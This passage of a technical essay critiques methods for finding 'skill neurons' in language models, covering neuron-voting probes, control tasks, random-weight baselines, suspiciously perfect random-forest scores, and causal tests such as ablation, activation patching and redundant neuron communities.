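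Alternatively, nearly all neurons may share one signal about which answer the model is leaning towards. If most of the neurons' output on a question favours "yes", almost any 64 of them will reflect that to some degree, including neurons that have nothing to do with paraphrases. Ranking would only separate the neurons that reflect it more clearly from those that reflect it less clearly.

If 64 neurons were each right 55% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their vote would be right about 79% of the time. With 8,192 such neurons, it would be right practically always, so even weak neurons would be worth adding. On PAWS, however, committees of 16 and 32 neurons did best on the validation questions, out of sizes up to 8,192, so the neurons must make many of the same mistakes.

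If thousands of neurons copied the model's lean towards one answer, they would tend to make the same mistakes. They would also do so if the model computed sameness of meaning once, imperfectly, and many neurons passed the result on. These two possibilities differ in whether the shared signal is still visible in the answer logits, so counting the useful neurons can't distinguish them. The shared mistakes are, however, evidence against the idea that thousands of neurons each hold their own piece of the skill.

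Language skill may not explain all of the lowest-ranked neurons' success. Wang and colleagues also searched for skill neurons in a RoBERTa model with random weights. Its best neurons distinguished business news from sports news 62.7% of the time and favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones 58.0% of the time. An untrained model has no answer to copy and no skill to represent, so these neurons must be responding to regularities in the wording. Neurons in a trained model could beat 50% by a few points in the same way.

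### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct experiment is to remove what the answer logits already contain and see whether the vote still predicts the label. If V is the share of neurons voting for "yes", one can fit

P(yes) = σ(αD + βV + γ)

and compare its accuracy on new questions with that of the classifier that uses D alone. This is conditional probing with the logit difference as the baseline. A less formal version sorts the test questions by D and looks at those with nearly the same value. If the vote can't tell matching from non-matching pairs among questions that look alike to the output, it is a copy.

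One could test the role of sign(a) just as easily by running the vote three times, with NeurGrad, with the plain derivative, and with only the sign of the activation. If the plain derivative did as well as NeurGrad, the votes would depend on how later layers use the neurons, and the account of polarity as a present contribution would matter much less. If the activation's sign did as well on its own, computing gradients would be unnecessary.

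Another control uses the gradients for two unrelated words, such as "table" and "green", on the same paraphrase questions. Training would again determine which neurons to use and how to read them, with "table" in place of "yes". If the vote's score fell to 50%, that would mean the vote depends on the answer words. If it stayed near 82%, the vote couldn't be copying the preference for "yes" over "no", but it also wouldn't need the supposed link between the neurons and the answer. The score would then most likely come from the signs of the activations.

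Replacing probabilities with logits would help on tasks with three or more options, because the tokens' own probabilities would no longer affect the Magn-Probe's comparison. When two options hold nearly all the probability, comparing logit gradients gives the same votes as comparing probability gradients, so this control can't explain the result on PAWS.

### Signs that neurons hold more than the answer

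There is also evidence, including the news results above, that internal values predict correctness better than the output does. In Ackermann and Ohmer's results, RoBERTa's best neurons beat the model on texts altered to mislead it. But both studies used labels to choose the neurons, and neither compared them with a classifier trained on the logits.

*Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no labels. A model writes 64 responses to the same question, and its neurons are used to pick one. A neuron counts as active if its contribution to a token the model has just written exceeds a threshold. The contribution is the neuron's gate value times the effect of its writing vector on that token's logit (leaving out x · k, the other factor in a gated neuron's activation). Each response has a set of active neurons, and the similarity of two responses is the number of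 neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

Neuron Agreement Decoding uses two patterns observed in Qwen3-4B-Think, a four-billion-parameter model, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Correct responses tend to activate fewer neurons than incorrect ones, and the sets of neurons they activate tend to resemble each other. The method has a variant for each pattern. One picks the response with the fewest active neurons, and the most successful one picks the response most similar to its nearest neighbours.

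The natural comparison is majority voting, which picks the final answer that most of the 64 responses agree on. On 60 AIME problems, the nearest-neighbour method gets 85.0% and majority voting gets 86.7%, a difference of one problem. An average response gets 74.6%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the nearest-neighbour method gets 68.7% and majority voting gets 68.2%. With an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model instead, the two methods tie exactly on both tests.

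These results are good for a method that doesn't use the answers, but they don't show that the neurons are a better guide to correctness than the answers are. Responses that reason in the same way share many tokens, and the method defines active neurons by their contribution to those tokens, so similar sets of neurons may largely reflect similar text. In that case, the most typical response would usually give the majority's answer, which would explain the ties. The number of active neurons also rises with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, so it partly duplicates information already available in the output.

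Programming tasks are a better test, because two correct programs can look different and there is no simple majority to follow. The results on these tasks are mixed, although the abstract reports that the method consistently beats the average response. With the Qwen model, the nearest-neighbour method gains 2.2 points on HumanEval and 1.4 on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, but loses 0.2 on the harder LiveCodeBench. With the DeepSeek model, it loses 2.5 points on HumanEval and 1.0 on LiveCodeBench.

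The best evidence that the vote adds information to the model's own answer is how early the signal appears. Chen and colleagues can choose among responses after the first 32 tokens of each and let the model finish only the chosen one, which saves 99% of the tokens with little loss of quality. A response to a competition problem rarely contains its final answer by then, so the signal can't simply be a copy of that answer. It might still reflect the model's confidence in those first tokens. Chen and colleagues argue against this with a plot in which responses with similar neuron activity often have different average entropies. A stronger test would pick responses by the entropy of the same 32 tokens and compare the scores, but they compare their method only with the average response and the majority vote.

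## Controls on the probe, the selection and the data

Even if a vote contains information that the answer logits lack, that information may not come from the model. The probe could have learned it from the labels, or the questions could contain clues to their answers. Researchers can check this by keeping the suspected source and removing any information the model might contribute. If the probe still scores well, the original score was at least partly an artefact.

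### Learning the labels by heart

Memorising is easiest to see with parts of speech. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell words apart could learn a list in which "cat" is a noun and "the" is an article. A test set wouldn't reveal this, because most of its words also occur in the training set.

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task for this case. They gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always be number 17 out of 45. No language model can have learned these labels, and a probe can predict them only by memorising the list. They trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors for both tasks and subtracted one score from the other:

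selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

The vectors came from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. On its first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech right, and a larger probe with a hidden layer got 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe got 71.2% and the larger one 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points.

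Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, but not that it did, since a large probe may find the grammar in the vectors and still have enough capacity to memorise labels.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the preference for small probes altogether. If the aim is to measure how much information the vectors h carry about a label Z, a weaker probe only gives a worse estimate, so one should use the best probe available. They also draw an awkward consequence. The model computes its vectors from the sentence, and computing can't add information about the label:

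I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; sentence)

By this measure, the raw text is always at least as good as the model's vectors. The argument is correct, but people who use probes usually want to know whether the model has put the information into a form that is easy to read. To test that, they have to limit the probe in some way.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort directly. Imagine that two people both have the vectors but only one has the labels, and she sends them to the other in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. If there are K possible labels and the first block has n₁ of them, the total number of bits is

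L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | probe trained on the earlier blocks)

Labels take fewer bits to encode when the probe can learn a simple pattern from a few examples than when it has to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov found cases on ELMo where accuracy on real and random labels differed by only a few points, but the random labels took several times as many bits.

The neuron votes would probably do well on this measure. In Zhao and colleagues' results, accuracy rises more slowly after about 128 training examples, which suggests that the votes depend on a pattern rather than a long list of cases. To calculate the measure properly, the vote would have to output probabilities, for example from the share of neurons that favour each answer.

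Hewitt and Liang's control task is harder to apply to the votes because it needs inputs that recur, as words do. Nearly every pair of sentences in PAWS is new, so with random labels for the pairs, any sound probe would score about 50% on the test set, and its selectivity would be its accuracy on the real task minus about 50 points. For tasks about a marked word or phrase, such as part-of-speech tagging, one could give each target word a random tag and leave the rest of the question unchanged.

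### Choosing among coins

A vote also has little capacity to memorise labels. A linear yes/no probe with 768 weights and a constant can reproduce any set of labels on 769 examples, unless their vectors happen to be affinely dependent. A single neuron with a fixed threshold can label a set of questions in only two ways: yes above the threshold and no below it, or the reverse.

Choosing which neuron to probe restores some of the freedom to fit chance patterns that a simple probe removes. Llama2-7B has 352,256 neurons, and each can be read in two directions, which gives 704,512 options, or about 19 bits of choice. If every neuron responded at random, about twenty would still classify fifteen yes/no questions perfectly.

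With more questions, neurons no longer get perfect scores by chance, but the best still score well above 50%. Random guessing on 1,000 questions gives a score with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. The best of 704,512 such scores will typically be between four and five standard deviations above 50%, at about 57%. On 128 questions, the standard deviation is 4.4 points and the best score will be about 70%. The neuron with that score will average 50% on new questions.

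A committee makes the problem worse. Suppose we rank the coin-tossers by their scores and let the best ones vote on the same questions that we used to rank them:

| Neurons voting | Score on the 1,000 questions used to choose them | Score on the 6,000 questions used to choose them | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| 16 | 71% | 59% | 50% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

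Each of the 1,024 neurons has been only slightly lucky, with about 55% right on the 1,000 questions. But they were lucky on different questions, and the vote adds their luck together. (The calculation assumes that the neurons toss their coins independently. Real neurons make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller.)

Scoring neurons on questions that weren't used to choose them removes this kind of luck completely. The 16 neurons' score of 82% on the 1,000 test questions of PAWS is 20 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so chance doesn't explain it. Wang and colleagues chose and scored their single neurons on the same validation set, so luck may have raised those scores.

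The test score measures how well the selected neurons perform as a group and gives little information about each one. If one neuron's long-run accuracy is 70% and another's is 69%, the second could easily score higher on 6,000 training questions. A second sample of questions might therefore produce a group with the same accuracy but largely different neurons. Repeating the selection on several random halves of the training set would show how many neurons are chosen consistently.

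Testing on fresh questions also doesn't rule out a shortcut that they share with the training questions, and PAWS may contain one. Some of its pairs were made by swapping words, and others by translating a sentence into another language and back, which yields far more true paraphrases. A neuron that responds to the style of back-translated text could therefore beat 50% without tracking meaning. Scoring the vote separately on the two kinds of pair would reveal this.

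To show how selection can mislead, researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They tested thousands of spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the study of neural networks has the same problem. Probes and several other methods give plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, so the paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative.

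### Models that have learned nothing

Probing a network with random weights tests whether the method gives positive results even when the model has learned nothing. Unlike the control task, which randomises the labels, this control keeps the labels and randomises the model.

Wang and colleagues ran a control of this kind when they searched for skill neurons in an untrained RoBERTa. Both that model and the trained one had random vectors as prompts, so prompt tuning couldn't help either. The first column of the table is a rough estimate of the best score that any of about 4.7 million combinations of neuron and prompt position would get on each validation set if they all guessed by coin toss. The other two columns are from Wang and colleagues.

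| Task | Luck alone | Best neuron, untrained model | Best neuron, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews | 52 | 52.8 | 78.1 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 54 | 58.0 | 76.7 |
| QNLI, does the text answer the question? | 52 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| AG News, business or sports | 52 | 62.7 | 96.0 |
| DBpedia, company or athlete | 52 | 60.9 | 98.8 |

The untrained model's best neuron is barely above chance on SST-2, but about ten points above chance on the two topic tasks. It can do this because a random network still preserves information about its input. Each neuron computes a random weighted sum of its inputs, and among tens of thousands of neurons, a few will happen to give positive weight to words like "match" and negative weight to words like "shares".

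The trained model's lead of 15 to 38 points is good evidence that training made the labels easier to read from single neurons. It is better evidence than the distance from 50%, which also reflects regularities that any network passes on.

The results on the three-way tasks are less encouraging. On MNLI, which tests inference between sentences, the untrained model gets 32.2% and the trained one 39.8%, while guessing gets 33.3%. On tweets the untrained model gets 48.3% and the trained one 48.2%. Wang and colleagues use 33.3% as the baseline here too, which is too low, because "neutral" is the correct label for 5,937 of the 12,284 test tweets and always answering "neutral" would therefore get 48.3%. The untrained model's classifier presumably did this, since its score had a standard deviation of 0.0 over five trials, which suggests that it gave every tweet the same answer. Without tuned prompts,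 the trained model's neurons do no better on tweets than the 48.3% baseline. With tuned prompts they reach 56.0%, which is less than eight points above that baseline, compared with 23 points above guessing.

More recently, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned collection. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automatic procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A high rating from that procedure is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned something, though the features of trained models may still be meaningful.

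Zhao and colleagues don't report a random-weight baseline for their votes. A random Llama2-7B could beat guessing on news topics, and perhaps on film reviews, because the sign that NeurGrad gives to a neuron depends partly on the sign of its activation, and activations in a random network carry some information about the wording. One might expect a score of 50% on paraphrases, since a random network has no preference between "yes" and "no" that follows the question. The baseline would only require running the same method with random weights.

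### The forest that is never wrong

The Tree-Probe, a random forest, has the highest scores in the paper. For each question, it takes one number from every neuron, indicating which answer option has the highest gradient. A decision tree checks one neuron's number after another, following a different branch depending on the number, until it reaches an end point with a label. The forest has 100 such trees and gives the answer that most of them give. Each tree learns from its own random resample of the training questions, with no limit on its depth.

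On nine of the 22 tasks the forest answers every test question correctly with at least one type of prompt (scores in percent):

| Task | Magn-Probe, zero-shot | Forest, zero-shot | Magn-Probe, few-shot | Forest, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GED, grammatical errors | 80.5 | 100 | 83.3 | 100 |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 79.2 | 100 | 82.1 | 100 |
| HaluEval, made-up statements | 75.1 | 100 | 77.7 | 100 |
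| CHUNK, types of phrase | 44.9 | 100 | 39.1 | 100 |
| NER, types of name | 44.9 | 100 | 49.7 | 100 |
| Amazon, star ratings | 46.8 | 100 | 56.8 | 100 |
| TempLAMA, year of a fact | 36.4 | 100 | 41.1 | 100 |
| MyriadLAMA, facts | 57.6 | 100 | 75.3 | 74.6 |
| M-POS, parts of speech in five languages | 39.3 | 77.4 | 51.3 | 100 |

Zhao and colleagues take the forest's success as a sign that the interplay among neurons is crucial for representing language skills. Its scores are much too high to support that conclusion. A probe that was wrong on 1% of questions on average would get 1,000 in a row right about once in 23,000 attempts, but the forest did so sixteen times.

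Some of the questions shouldn't be answerable with certainty. Two customers can write much the same review and give four stars and five. The questions about years have a worse problem, because the wrong options are random years between 2009 and 2020, and the description of the dataset doesn't mention removing years in which the fact was also true. One question asks for the year in which Pete Hoekstra held the position of United States representative, and the options are 2013, 2014, 2018 and 2011. Hoekstra left Congress in January 2011, so the answer is 2011. If 2010 had also been an option, there would have been two right answers and no way to know which one was marked correct. Llama2-7B gets 24% on this task without solved examples, about the same as guessing.

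A random forest is reliably perfect only on its own training questions. A tree of unlimited depth keeps splitting until all the questions at each end point have the same label, so it gives the right label for every question in its resample. Each question is in the resamples of about 63 of the 100 trees, which is enough for its training label to win the vote. This happens with any labels, including random ones.

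The sizes of the forests fit this explanation. When neurons separate the answers well, a tree can stop early and needs few of them. The zero-shot forest for film reviews is right 97% of the time and uses 15,892 neurons, the one for fact checking is right 79% of the time and uses 45,564, and the one for common-sense questions is right 57% of the time and uses 96,696. The forest for years uses 113,786 neurons, more than any other, although it should be small if it had found a rule that always works. Each of its trees has more than 1,100 splits, with only about three different training questions at each end point. A forest like this looks as if it found hardly any pattern and memorised the questions one by one, which should make it bad at new questions.

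MyriadLAMA and M-POS each allow a comparison within the same task. The forest for MyriadLAMA uses 80,167 neurons when its accuracy is perfect and 70,446 when its accuracy is 74.6%. The forest for M-POS uses 95,537 when its accuracy is perfect and 90,001 when it is 77.4%. In both tasks, the answers were harder to separate for the forest with perfect accuracy.

The simplest way test questions could have got into the training set is through duplicates in the dataset. But if the prompts with and without solved examples used the same questions, both had the same duplicates, so duplicates can't explain why MyriadLAMA loses its perfect score and M-POS gains one. A mistake in individual runs, such as loading the training file twice, would explain it more easily. The correct answer could also have been included in the forest's inputs, though one would then expect smaller trees.

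Training and test questions may also partly overlap, and in three of the multilingual tasks this may be unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues included each item in their multilingual facts, inference questions and product reviews in all five languages. If they then split the questions at random, more than 99% of the test items would have a translation in the training set. They don't say whether they kept translations together. But the forest scored between 45% and 68% on these tasks, so this kind of overlap isn't enough to produce a perfect score.

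The data and code are public, so the matter could be settled. The Hugging Face listing for the film reviews has separate files for training, validation and testing, in sizes close to the stated ratio of 6:1:1, so any fault in that task needn't lie in the data. Searching each task's files for repeated questions would be quick. A more thorough check is to give every question a random label and run the whole program again. On TempLAMA, a sound program would then get about 25%. If the forest still got 100%, it must already have seen the test questions or their labels.

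The forest already appears in the first version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues, where it beats the model's own answers by nearly 30 points. Their conference paper reports only the two voting probes. It gives no reason for leaving out the forest, but its main text is only four pages, so there may not have been room.

Much of the case for interplay among neurons depends on the tasks where the forest scores perfectly. With few-shot prompts, the forest leads the Magn-Probe by an average of 19 points on all 22 tasks, but by only 7 on the 14 where it isn't perfect. Also excluding Stereoset and language identification, which have problems of their own, reduces the lead to about 3 points. The remaining gains are mostly on tasks where each answer token has a fixed meaning, such as news topics (+12) and inference (+10). For example, if a neuron favours "b" whenever the text is about business,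 a forest can use it to identify business even though the correct letter is "c", whereas a vote counts it as support for "b". On common-sense questions and two tests of facts, where the letters change meaning each time, the forest is within two points of the vote.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the depth of the trees and concluded that shallow trees work best for factual tasks and deep trees for linguistic ones. Seven tasks did best with a depth limit of 256 or more, and the few-shot forest scores perfectly on all seven. One of them, TempLAMA, is a factual task, yet it did best with the deepest trees. Part-of-speech tagging did best with a limit of 64 in English and 256 in the multilingual version. The advantage of deep trees seems more closely related to perfect scores than to the type of skill, as it would be if deep trees did better by memorising.

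The votes are much less vulnerable to this fault. Even if some test questions had been in the training set, a committee of 16 neurons could have memorised very little about them. Larger committees could have gained more, but there is no sign that they did. On types of phrase with few-shot prompts, the Polar-Probe's committee of 8,192 neurons scores 28%, barely above guessing. The forests' perfect scores are a reason to distrust their results, and perhaps to check the code behind the others, but the 82% on paraphrases doesn't depend on the forests.

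### A good probe or a good ranking

On news topics with few-shot prompts, the forest scores 81% and the Magn-Probe 69%, using the same model and the same gradients. The two differ only in how they combine the neurons, so a probe's score can't measure the neurons alone.

Antverg and Belinkov examined this problem in studies that rank neurons and then test the ranking. Researchers usually train a probe, use it to rank the neurons, and then measure the same probe's accuracy with only the top few. High accuracy could then mean either that the ranking is good or that the probe performs well despite a bad ranking.

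They separated the two by exchanging parts. Their neurons are coordinates of BERT's word vectors, and the properties are grammatical ones, such as tense, gender and number. They used two probes. One is an ordinary linear probe. The other, the Gaussian probe, assumes that each coordinate follows a bell curve for each label and asks which label's curves fit the word best. The rankings came from three methods:

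- The linear method ranks coordinates by the size of their weights in a trained linear probe.
- The Gaussian method starts with the most informative coordinate and keeps adding the one that helps the probe most.
- Probeless, their own method, trains nothing. It ranks a coordinate by how much its average value differs between labels.

They tested each probe with each ranking, with that ranking reversed, and with a random ranking. Finding the best set of coordinates is infeasible, so all three ranking methods only approximate it.

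They did this for 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In almost half, every proper ranking did better than a random one, and a random one did better than every reversed one, as one would hope. In the rest, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the other probe with its best ranking, once there were enough neurons. The Gaussian probe won this way in some combinations and the linear probe in others. Where the linear probe won, the Gaussian probe sometimes got worse as it received more neurons, and could fall below the score for always giving the most common label.

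Control tasks helped to explain the first pattern. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one with every ranking, so it was better at memorising which word has which label. The pattern was especially common for parts of speech, where a small set of words such as pronouns and articles makes up much of the data, so memorising their labels raises accuracy.

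The probes also didn't always perform best with their own neuron rankings. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking when it used few neurons, but better with its own when it used many. A claim that one method finds the most important neurons may therefore be true for ten neurons but false for a hundred.

Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both score neurons with the same kind of probe that ranked them, which Antverg and Belinkov warn against. Zhao and colleagues find that accuracy falls gradually down the ranking, but this shows only that the ranking is better than its reverse, a minimal requirement. A more informative test would give the top 16 neurons from each ranking method, and 16 random neurons, to the same logistic regression. If the random neurons did nearly as well, the choice of neurons would matter little, and the name "skill neuron" would be hard to defend.

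Another approach is to look for neurons that several methods select. If three methods each picked 100 of the 768 coordinates at random, they would share about 1.7. Antverg and Belinkov found more than that in every combination. Probeless also tended to pick the same coordinates in different languages. For grammatical number, 70 of its top 100 in Spanish were also in its top 100 in French, compared with 13 expected by chance. This much overlap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

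Agreement between rankings is weaker evidence when the methods behind them share an assumption. The linear and Probeless rankings usually overlapped the most, and Antverg and Belinkov point out that both methods select coordinates that separate the labels. If a shortcut in the data separates the labels, both will select the coordinates that follow the shortcut. The ranking that gives a probe its best score also may not be the one that best identifies the neurons the model uses. Probeless usually did worse than the other two when the rankings were scored with a probe, but in most cases it did better when Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons and examined the model's output.

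## Whether the model uses the neurons a probe finds

A neuron can pass every control on the probe, the selection of neurons and the data without having any effect on the model's answer. To test whether the model uses the neuron, researchers have to change its activation while the model is running and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

### Three ways to change a neuron

The crudest method is to add a random number to a neuron's activation, so that the neuron still writes its vector but by an unreliable amount. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with the neuron's average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the value the same neuron has when the model runs on a second input. Some papers call activation patching an interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms.

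*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains the advantage of patching over ablation with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". The model's activations on this prompt also reflect that the sentence is in English and about a location. Ablating a neuron can spoil the answer if the neuron matters for any of these things. Patching in its value from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest. It also allows the more specific prediction that "Paris" should gain on "Rome".

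All three methods can put the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. Replacing its output with the average gives 2, a value it never has. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that setting activations to zero typically creates states that did not occur in training. It describes an alternative, resample ablation, in which researchers insert the neuron's values from many other inputs and average the effects. In the example, half of those values would be 4 and half 0. Patching also uses real values, but it combines one neuron's value from one sentence with everything else from another, and that combination may be new to the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the method or the measure can change the conclusion.

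Redundancy causes the opposite error, making important neurons look unimportant. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, copying a wrong value into one of them has no effect. Their role shows up when both have wrong values, because restoring either one brings back the right answer. If the model needs both neurons, only copying in wrong values can find them one at a time. The guide describes copying in a wrong value as a test of whether a component is necessary, and restoring the right value as a test of whether it is sufficient. It also warns that some components compensate only when others fail. In one case they compensated for about 70% of the loss, so ablation revealed only 30% of the original component's effect.

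### Early tests on skill neurons and grammar

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested their skill neurons by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to RoBERTa's activations, starting with the most predictive neurons and working down the ranking. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to randomly chosen neurons.

Random neurons aren't an ideal comparison, though. They come from all layers, while skill neurons are mostly in the upper ones, and the same noise does more damage in a neuron that writes a longer vector. The noise was also large for this model. If RoBERTa's activations are like BERT's, which average about −0.04 and can't go below about −0.17, the noise would push a typical neuron's activation below that minimum roughly one time in ten.

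Comparing tasks gives better evidence, because the neurons being compared are all good predictors of something. Adding noise to the neurons that best predicted the sentiment of film reviews also greatly reduced performance on tweets. Across the seven tasks, performance on a task generally depended more on neurons found using the same type of task than on neurons found using other types. The label words can't explain this, since the tasks shared them. The neurons also mattered when Wang and colleagues adapted RoBERTa without soft prompts, either by adding small trainable layers or by retraining only its bias terms (the constants added in its calculations).

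The result depends on how one ranks the neurons. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues reported that neurons that respond selectively to one class are no more important than others. Wang and colleagues applied that team's selectivity measure to RoBERTa and found that disrupting the selective neurons did no more damage than disrupting random ones. Selectivity and predictivity both measure how a neuron responds to the label, but only predictivity picked out neurons that the model depended on.

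In the top nine layers, Wang and colleagues also tried leaving only the skill neurons active (the best 2%, about 550 in all) and holding the rest at their average activations. Accuracy on one set of film reviews fell only from 91.8% to 89.3%, and on MNLI, the test of inference, from 76.8% to 70.0%. But they tuned new prompts for the reduced model, which could have adapted it to whichever neurons were left. They give no scores for a random 2%, so it's hard to know how much the choice of neurons contributed.

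Unlike the experiments above, Antverg and Belinkov's tested a prediction about which wrong answer the model would give. They changed coordinates of multilingual BERT's word vectors and checked whether the model then produced the right word in the wrong grammatical form, such as "slept" for "sleeps", as it should if the coordinates affect only tense.

Ablation had little effect, as setting about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 to zero caused no additional errors. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words such as "and" or, after 80% to 90% of the coordinates were removed, meaningless punctuation. One likely reason for the small effect is that no words were hidden, so the model only had to reproduce a word that was already in the sentence.

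They had more success when they moved the coordinates towards another label. If q(past) and q(present) are the average vectors for past and present verbs, they changed each selected coordinate hⱼ of a present-tense verb to

hⱼ + αⱼ × (qⱼ(past) − qⱼ(present))

where αⱼ was 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate and shrank towards zero further down the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving 50 coordinates produced the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, and errors of any kind 49% of the time. Setting the same 50 to zero caused errors 1% of the time and never the predicted kind. A researcher who had tried only ablation would have concluded that the model didn't use these coordinates.

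The ranking methods also finished in a different order than in the probe experiments. For English tense in the last layer, the Gaussian ranking needed 120 coordinates to produce the predicted error 41% of the time, while Probeless needed 30 to reach 46%. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the coordinates that best encode a property aren't always the ones the model uses.

The comparison favours Probeless, however. The intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to the same difference in averages that Probeless uses for its ranking, so the coordinates Probeless ranks highest move the most. The movements are also extreme, since the top coordinate moves eight times the normal distance between the labels. The coordinates that encode a property can certainly differ from those the model uses, but this experiment probably exaggerates the difference.

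### Swapping values between prompts

Patching avoids these extreme values. Huang and colleagues used it in 2023 to test the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, times and places) that together covered 27% of the descriptions. They then gave GPT-2 XL tasks that depended on these concepts, such as converting miles to kilometres.

For each task, they patched between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer or group of layers. They ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's description of each one matched the concept, by how closely its activation tracked the concept in the test prompts, or at random. The ranking by description did about as well as the random one on every concept except numbers, where it did somewhat better. The ranking by activation did far better than both. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in the activation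 ranking accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

The neurons that encoded a concept tended to be the ones the model used, as long as researchers measured the encoding directly instead of relying on a description. But 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is about 1,280 neurons. This result is also easier to get in the first layer, because copying many of its neurons at a word's position comes close to replacing the word. Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

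They also trained linear probes to recognise the described concepts from either well-matched or random neurons. With one neuron, the probes scored 0.60 on well-matched neurons and 0.29 on random ones, where 1 is perfect. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. A probe on a small group of neurons can therefore do well even when nobody selected those neurons for the concept, which makes it more important to test independently whether the model uses them.

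### Neurons that cover for one another

The early studies started with a task or a description and then looked for neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, worked in the other direction. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and estimated each neuron's influence on the model's top prediction as

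|a × d log p / da|

which multiplies the activation by the gradient of the prediction's log-probability. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, looked for neurons that kept appearing together, and called these groups communities.

One community consists of six neurons, each in a different layer. It acts just after the article "an", when the next word should start with a vowel sound. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely next word is "essential". Without the six neurons, it is "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article.

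To measure the damage, Shilov and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities before (p) and after (q) a change:

D = Σₜ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

The divergence is zero when the model's predictions don't change. If the model had been certain of one token, a divergence of 0.06 would mean that the token still had a probability of 94%, and a divergence of 5 would mean less than 1%. On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", setting the six neurons to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99. Setting six random neurons to zero had almost no effect. When the researchers instead kept the six neurons, along with four others that are active on almost any text, and removed the rest of the roughly 86,000 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053.

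The effect is also specific. The full community passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency on 20,339 of the prompts set aside for testing, and 99.7% of these prompts ended in the article "an".

Yet none of the six neurons is necessary on its own. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community had passed, removed the other neurons in the six layers as before, and then tried every combination of the six:

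| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

Ablating one neuron at a time would have made all six seem unimportant, including the one in layer 14 that produces most of the effect when it acts alone. The researchers call this redundant voting. It differs from the voting in a probe because the model itself adds up the contributions, and their sizes matter. Gradients miss this redundancy too, because they measure the effect of slightly changing one neuron while the others stay fixed.

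In one community of seven neurons that helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so not every community is redundant. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether ablating a single neuron is informative.

These are better causal tests than those of 2022, but they cover little of what the model does. Communities of at most 128 neurons explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts. A language model sorted one set of communities by function and put 42.3% of them under common phrases such as "each other", but only 3.7% under retrieval and computation. Most communities have a much narrower function than a skill such as recognising paraphrases.

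### Helpful neurons and lucky answers

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran experiments closer to Zhao and colleagues', using Llama2-7B and two similar models on four-option multiple-choice questions. They used their method, NeuronLLM, to look for "good" neurons that help with a task and "bad" ones that inhibit it.

A model can pick the right letter by luck, and a neuron that favours "A" will look helpful whenever "A" is correct. Li and colleagues therefore wrote three versions of every question with the options in different orders, and added up each neuron's scores over all three. They also discarded neurons that seemed to help the model on one question and inhibit it on another. One of their measures counts a model as understanding a question only if it gets at least two of the three versions right. This reduces the effect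 of luck, but a model guessing at random would still pass 16% of the time.

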